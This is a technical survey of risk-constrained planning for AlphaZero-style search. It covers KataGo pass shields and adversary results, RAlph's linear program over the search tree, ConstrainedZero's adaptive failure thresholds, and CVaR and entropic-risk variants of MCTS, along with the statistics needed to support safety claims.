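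Wang and colleagues tested a very simple shield. When KataGo played without search, their first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The rule blocked the trick completely and weakened KataGo only slightly. The protected version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both searched. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected KataGo. That adversary discovered the ring attack and won all 1,048 test games in which KataGo played without search.

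## Can the search keep the probability of catastrophe below a limit?

A shield limits the risk of each decision, but an operator usually cares about the total risk. She might accept a 1% chance of wrecking her plant in a year and want as much output as possible within that limit. Two programs, RAlph and ConstrainedZero, build such a limit into an AlphaZero-style search. Both predict the probability of failure in addition to the policy and the value.

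### Failure states and chance constraints

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, take an ordinary MDP and mark some of its states as failure states. An agent that enters one stays there and earns nothing more, like a robot at the bottom of a lift shaft. The risk of a policy is the probability that the agent ever reaches a failure state. A chance constraint keeps this probability at or below a limit Δ:

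$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{the agent ever reaches a failure state}) \le \Delta.$$

Discounting shrinks later rewards but not the risk, so a failure in ten years counts as much as one tomorrow.

The gambler who limits her probability of ruin to 0.05 has a problem of this kind, which Threshold UCT solved by treating the limit as a cost budget. Her best plan includes a coin toss, as is typical for such problems. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) finds that the best policy under a limit on failure is a random mixture of deterministic policies. Earlier methods considered only policies with the lowest possible failure probability, so they would always give the gambler her careful plan. Otsubo thinks this restriction can be too cautious.

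The constraint can also limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, as in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026). Suppose the delivery company may have more than three late parcels on at most 5% of its days. It would not be allowed to deliver ten parcels late every tenth day, even though that averages only one a day. The best decision depends on how many parcels are already late that day, so Lu and Yi add the remaining allowance to the state. The probability of exceeding the threshold then satisfies its own Bellman equation.

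### RAlph: a linear program over the search tree

RAlph, whose name combines "risk" and "Alpha", predicts three things for each state: the expected payoff, the risk, and the prior probabilities of the actions. To choose an action, it goes through four steps:

1. Run simulations much as AlphaZero does. When the search expands a state, it adds every possible outcome of every action, each with its own predictions. A failure state gets a risk of 1.
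2. Solve a linear program over the finished tree to find the best probabilities for the actions.
3. Draw an action from those probabilities and carry it out.
4. Adjust the limit to what happened, and continue from the new state.

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums, so standard software can solve it quickly. The unknowns here are the probabilities *x* with which the agent reaches each node of the tree. At every node, the probabilities of the actions have to add up to the probability of reaching the node. The environment then divides each action's probability among its outcomes in known proportions. For the leaves ℓ of the tree, the program solves

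$$\max_x \sum_\ell x_\ell\,(\text{payoff so far} + \text{predicted payoff}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\ell x_\ell\, r_\ell \le \Delta,$$

where *r* is the predicted risk at the leaf and later payoffs are discounted.

Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with two actions and a limit of 0.6. The risky action earns 1, then leads to a failure state half the time and back to the starting state otherwise. The safe action earns nothing and leads to a quiet state. RAlph predicts a risk of 0.4 for the starting state and 0.1 for the quiet one. The risky action therefore has a risk of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the safe action has a risk of 0.1. If the program plays the risky action with probability *x*, it needs

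$$0.7x + 0.1(1-x) \le 0.6,$$

so *x* can be at most 5/6. The risky action pays more, so RAlph plays it with exactly that probability. A program that could not randomise would have to play safe every time, because 0.7 is above the limit.

Suppose the agent takes the risky action, which has a 0.5 probability of failure, and survives. The total risk is 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the risk from now on. To keep the total at or below 0.6, the new limit on *r* has to be 0.2.

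This calculation treats the risky action as certain. If it also included the one-in-six chance that the agent would have played safe, the new limit could be 0.4, because 5/6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.6. RAlph does account for the branches that were possible but did not happen, and for each one it uses the lowest risk achievable in that part of the tree.

That assumption is optimistic and seems to let the program exceed its limit. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states, each of which has a safe plan and a more profitable risky one. With an overall limit of 0.1, the program can assume in either state that it would have taken no risk in the other, which raises its limit in the current state to 0.2. If it takes that much risk in both states, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2.

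Sometimes no plan in the tree keeps the risk within the limit. RAlph then raises the limit to the lowest risk achievable in the tree and solves the linear program again, so it doesn't guarantee the original limit. Raising the limit is sensible when no safe plan exists, but it can also happen because the risk predictions are too pessimistic.

During training, RAlph assumes that the predictions are at fault, so it ignores the linear program and explores actions in proportion to their search scores. This is acceptable only in a simulator.

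RAlph stores its predictions in a table with one entry per state. After each batch of training episodes, it calculates how often a failure followed each state and moves the stored risk towards that frequency. The table can't generalise to states the agent has never visited and, like a search, it can miss a rare failure. Brázdil and colleagues left the use of neural networks to later work.

### Tests in mazes and a random walk

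In RAlph's main test, a robot collects gold in a maze with traps, each of which has a small chance of destroying the robot. Every piece of gold doubles the number of states, because the state must record whether the robot has taken it. The largest maze is only five squares by five but has about 6.5 million states.

The second test, the random walk, is a longer version of the gambler's problem. An agent with a small amount of money repeatedly chooses between a safer and a riskier bet, and fails if it loses everything.

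The comparison program was RAMCP, which uses a similar search and linear program but learns nothing between episodes. Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes, and a dash means the program did not finish within an hour.

| Task | States | Limit | RAMCP: risk | RAMCP: payoff | RAlph: risk | RAlph: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 30.8 | 0.094 | 46.8 |
| Maze 2 | 44 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.075 | 65.8 |
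| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 0.1 | 0.649 | 93.2 | 0.001 | 281.7 |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.062 | 1,311.1 |
| Random walk | 50 | 0.05 | 0.234 | 17.8 | 0.035 | 23.3 |
| Random walk | 200 | 0.05 | – | – | 0.007 | 97.3 |

RAMCP also includes the limit in a linear program, but this does little good if the search hasn't found a plan that meets the limit. In Maze 3, RAMCP failed more than six times as often as allowed. Without learned predictions, it often hit walls or went round in circles. It was also too slow to find a good plan in the time available, although it added about three times as many nodes to its trees as RAlph did, even counting those RAlph added during training. Running five times as many simulations per decision reduced its risk only to 0.411.

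In the random walk, RAlph learned to bet safely when it had little money and to take more risk when it had more, as the gambler does in her careful plan.

In the largest maze, RAlph earned 1,270 with a limit of zero and never failed. With a limit of 0.1 it earned 1,311. With no limit, when its behaviour is close to AlphaZero's, it earned 1,276 and failed 11% of the time. The limit helped because it kept the program out of dangerous parts of the maze, leaving a smaller area to learn.

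RAlph could also find unusual plans when the limit was zero. In one small maze, a random sideways shift could push the robot into a trap on the direct route to the gold. RAlph kept the robot circling the four squares on the safe side until a random shift pushed it past the trap, though this took some tuning.

The linear program needs the exact probability of every outcome, so RAlph can't be used directly with a simulator that only draws samples. A learned model could estimate these probabilities, but low prediction error would not make the estimates safe to use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that models like MuZero's may omit facts that matter for safety.

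### ConstrainedZero: limits when the state is hidden

BetaZero is a version of AlphaZero for problems where the state, such as the altitude of an approaching aircraft, is known only from noisy measurements. It plans with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, which it updates after each measurement. Treating the belief as the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. The network receives a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation.

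Updating beliefs takes a lot of computation, so searches are short and visit counts are a crude guide to the best action. BetaZero therefore multiplies each action's share of the visits by the exponential of its average value and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the PUCT example, this raises move B's probability after 16 visits from 0.31 to 0.36.

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, give BetaZero's network an extra output for the probability of failure. Its training target is 1 if the agent fails at that point or later in the episode, and 0 otherwise. During a simulation, the program combines the immediate probability of failure *p* with the network's estimate *p*′ for the future:

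$$p + (1-p)\,p'.$$

If the immediate risk is 0.02 and the future risk is 0.1, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, though a further weight can reduce the influence of the future estimate. The search averages these totals for each action, as it does with values, to get a failure estimate *F*.

Constrained PUCT then follows the action with the highest PUCT score among those whose *F* is below a threshold. In the PUCT example, B had the highest score, 0.55, and A came second with 0.37. If the threshold were 0.01 and the failure estimates were 0.03 for B and 0.005 for A, the search would follow A.

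The check applies at every level of the tree, whereas a shield outside the planner checks only the action the planner has already chosen. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that such a shield can lead to worse plans, because the planner does not account for later safety.

A fixed threshold causes trouble when every action exceeds it, so ConstrainedZero keeps a separate threshold for each belief in the tree. It starts at the target limit Δ₀. After each new failure estimate, it changes as follows:

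$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Delta(b) + \eta\,(1-\Delta_0) & \text{if } F > \Delta(b),\\ \Delta(b) - \eta\,\Delta_0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where η is a small step size. With a target of 0.01, one estimate above the threshold raises it by as much as 99 estimates below would lower it. The program also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest failure estimates of the actions tried so far, so at least one action always remains available. The threshold used to select actions never goes below the target.

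The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping the share of wrong predictions near a chosen level. Its guarantee covers how often estimates exceed the threshold, not how often the agent fails. In the main experiments η was 0.00001, so a thousand increases in a row would add only about 0.01. Most of the loosening probably comes from the requirement that one action remain available, which can raise the threshold to any level in a single step.

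### Three benchmarks and an ablation

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three problems:

- **LightDark.** An agent moves along a line and has to stop at the origin. Its position measurements are more precise near a lit area ten units away, so the careful plan is to go there first and then come back. Stopping in the wrong place is a failure.
- **Collision avoidance.** An aircraft climbs, descends or stays level to avoid another one, with small penalties for raising an alert or reversing direction. Coming too close is a failure.
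- **CO₂ storage.** An operator decides where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, using uncertain measurements of the rock. Any leak is a failure.

They also tested versions with parts removed (an ablation). Each cell gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average return.

| Version | LightDark (limit 0.01) | Collision avoidance (limit 0.01) | CO₂ storage (limit 0.05) |
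|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Network's policy without search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |
| Value output only, one step ahead | 0.72; 28.00 | 0.16; −0.20 | 0.38; 4.27 |
| Failure output only, one step ahead | 0.80; 0.05 | 0.00; −1.62 | 0.00; 0.00 |

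The fixed threshold is the stricter rule, so its poor results are surprising. The likely reason is that an untrained network's failure estimates are far above 0.01 for every action. Constrained PUCT gives forbidden actions a score of zero, so if every action is forbidden, they all tie and the scores can't guide the search. The network then learns from those poor choices.

The fixed-threshold version also received twice as much reward on LightDark as the full program. The reward did not penalize failure and later rewards were discounted, so stopping early and being right a third of the time gave a higher return than making the long trip to the light. When the reward leaves out the harm, avoiding it depends heavily on the constraint.

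The last row shows the opposite mistake. On CO₂ storage, an agent that only minimised the predicted risk never caused a leak but earned nothing.

The network's policy did almost as well alone as with search, which fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search helps MuZero mostly during training.

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran ordinary BetaZero with many penalties for failure, from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero combined safety and return better than BetaZero did with any of these penalties, without a search for a suitable penalty. Moss and colleagues concede that adjusting the threshold can make the agent miss its target, because the failure estimates are approximate.

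### How many runs a safety claim needs

ConstrainedZero had no collisions in 100 runs, but this does not show that it met its limit of 1%. If the true failure rate were 3%, the probability of seeing no failure in 100 runs would be

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05.$$

The result is compatible with a rate near 3%, three times the limit. The single failure on LightDark is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.7%, and the five leaks with a rate of up to about 10%. The runs were simulated, so the team could have done many more with only extra computing time.

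It takes 299 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%. If the program sometimes fails, the number of runs needed depends on how far its true failure rate is below the limit. The table shows roughly how many runs would give an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 |
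| 0.8% | 14,000 |
| 0.9% | 59,000 |

Halving the gap between a planner's failure probability and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to show that the planner stays below it. This makes chance-constrained planners hard to check, because one that uses its whole risk allowance ends up close to the limit. RAlph's 35 failures in 1,000 random walks are good evidence that its failure probability was below the limit of 0.05. Its 94 failures in 1,000 runs of the smallest maze are too close to the limit of 0.1 to show whether its failure probability was below that limit.

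Lu and Yi prove that learning a safe policy from samples has the same difficulty. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and a discount factor γ, the number of samples they need grows like

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ε is the acceptable loss of return and ρ is the safety margin, the distance between the limit and the failure probability of the policies used for comparison. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

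Their algorithm draws the same number of next states from a simulator for every state and action. It considers all the models that fit these samples reasonably well and calculates each policy's failure probability under the worst of them. Some of these models allow outcomes that never appeared in the samples.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of states and actions, each with two possible outcomes, and the required confidence is 95%. If a disaster never appears in 1,000 samples of an action, the upper bound on its probability is still 1.4%. After 10,000 samples without a disaster, the bound drops to 0.17%.

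The guarantee holds for all the policies at once, so choosing the most profitable policy that passes doesn't invalidate it. If none passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved", whereas RAlph loosens the limit. However, the algorithm needs a list of every state and a known cap on the number of outcomes per action. Lu and Yi also assume a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass. The algorithm can't handle a problem as large as Go.

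### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats all failures alike, so an operator who also cares about their size may prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average cost in the worst episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[C \mid C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\bigr],$$

where VaR, the value at risk, is the cost that separates the worst 1 − α of episodes from the rest. For the delivery company with ten late parcels every tenth day and none otherwise, the CVaR at α = 0.9 is ten.

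A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint. If the CVaR at level α is at most τ, the cost exceeds τ in at most a fraction 1 − α of episodes. When a catastrophe costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a CVaR limit of 0.5 at α = 0.9 is equivalent to a 5% limit on the probability of catastrophe.

The search in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) maximises expected reward subject to such a limit. It subtracts from each action's score a penalty proportional to the action's estimated CVaR, and increases the penalty's weight whenever the estimate exceeds the remaining budget.

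Their main theorem has two conditions. The estimated CVaR must already be within the limit, and the search must have visited each node at least

$$N \ge \frac{4}{(1-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times, where *K* is the number of constraints. The true CVaR then exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one constraint, α = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 148,000 visits per node, whereas AlphaZero's training searches use 800 simulations for the whole tree. The factor (1 − α)² appears because only the worst tenth of the samples says anything about the tail.

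Zhang and colleagues' proof treats the samples at a node as independent, but the search changes its choices as it learns, so later samples depend on earlier ones. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT was wrong for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also set the number of samples equal to the number of steps in an episode, although these are different quantities. The theorem is better read as a rough guide to how fast the error shrinks than as a safety guarantee.

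A second version, W-MCTS, adds a margin to the estimated CVaR that shrinks with the square root of the visits:

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The constant ε₀ represents how wrong the model might be. After *T* simulations, the stated confidence is at least 1 − 2/*T*² − 2exp(−2ε₀²), so ε₀ has to be about 1.36 to reach 95%. With this ε₀ and α = 0.9, the margin takes about 18,500 visits to fall to 0.1.

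On the highway task in a simple driving simulator, plain MCTS had a CVaR of 0.70, the first version 0.30 and W-MCTS 0.24. Both new versions also earned more reward than plain MCTS, and the results on the other three driving tasks were similar. The cost limit was 0.2 per step. If the reported figures are on the same scale as the limit, no method stayed within it on any of the tasks, though the new versions came closest.

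### Worst cases at every step

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) maximises the CVaR of the reward itself and sets no separate limit. Its search stores a whole distribution of results for each action instead of an average. If one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, both average 5, but the average of the worst tenth of results is 5 for the first and 0 for the second.

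They use nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step. Suppose an agent tosses two coins and earns 1 unit for each head, and CVaR averages the worst half of outcomes. CVaR of the total is 0.5. Nested CVaR counts only the worst half of each toss, which is tails, so it is 0. Nested CVaR can be much more pessimistic, but the program can calculate it backwards from the last step, like an ordinary value.

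For this target, Trinh and colleagues prove that the average error at the root shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' proof, theirs accounts for the changing choices deeper in the tree. It assumes bounded rewards, a fixed search depth, finitely many actions and outcomes, and a single best action in each state. Storing the distributions on a fixed grid or with a limited number of points adds more error.

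### Entropic risk

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses another measure, which gives large costs exponentially more weight:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr].$$

The entropic risk is close to the average cost when β is near 0, and it approaches the worst possible cost as β grows. For example, suppose an agent must choose between an action that always costs 0.01 and one that costs 1 once in 1,000 times and nothing otherwise. With β = 1, the second action has an entropic risk of 0.0017, so the agent prefers it. With β = 10, its risk is 0.31, so the agent chooses the first.

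Entropic risk also gives an upper bound on the probability of a disaster:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge c) \le e^{\beta(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) - c)}.$$

In the example with β = 10 and *c* = 1, the bound is about 0.001, which is the true probability. But the search only makes the entropic risk as small as it can and never compares it with a limit. If its simulations miss the disaster, its estimate of the risk will be too low.

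The algorithm replaces the averages in the tree with entropic estimates and uses a larger exploration bonus than UCT. For problems with discrete states and actions, bounded costs and a fixed number of steps, the estimate at the root provably converges to the best achievable entropic risk. The error again shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. But the bound includes a factor of exp(2β*R*), where *R* is the largest possible cost. With *R* = 1 and β = 25, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound is too loose to guarantee useful accuracy for any search a computer could run.

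The method did much better in practice than the bound suggests. On two small problems where the exact answer was available, it came close to that answer in 18 of 19 settings. In a third problem, a robot had to pack groceries into as few bags as possible without crushing or spilling anything. Over 500 episodes, raising β from 1 to 25 reduced accidents from 40 to 7.

An older search, adapted to minimise the same measure, reduced the accidents from 40 to 5, so the new algorithm's advantage is mainly its proof. Seven accidents in 500 episodes is a rate of 1.4%. An operator who wanted at most 1% would have to test larger values of β by trial and error, because β does not directly specify a probability of failure.
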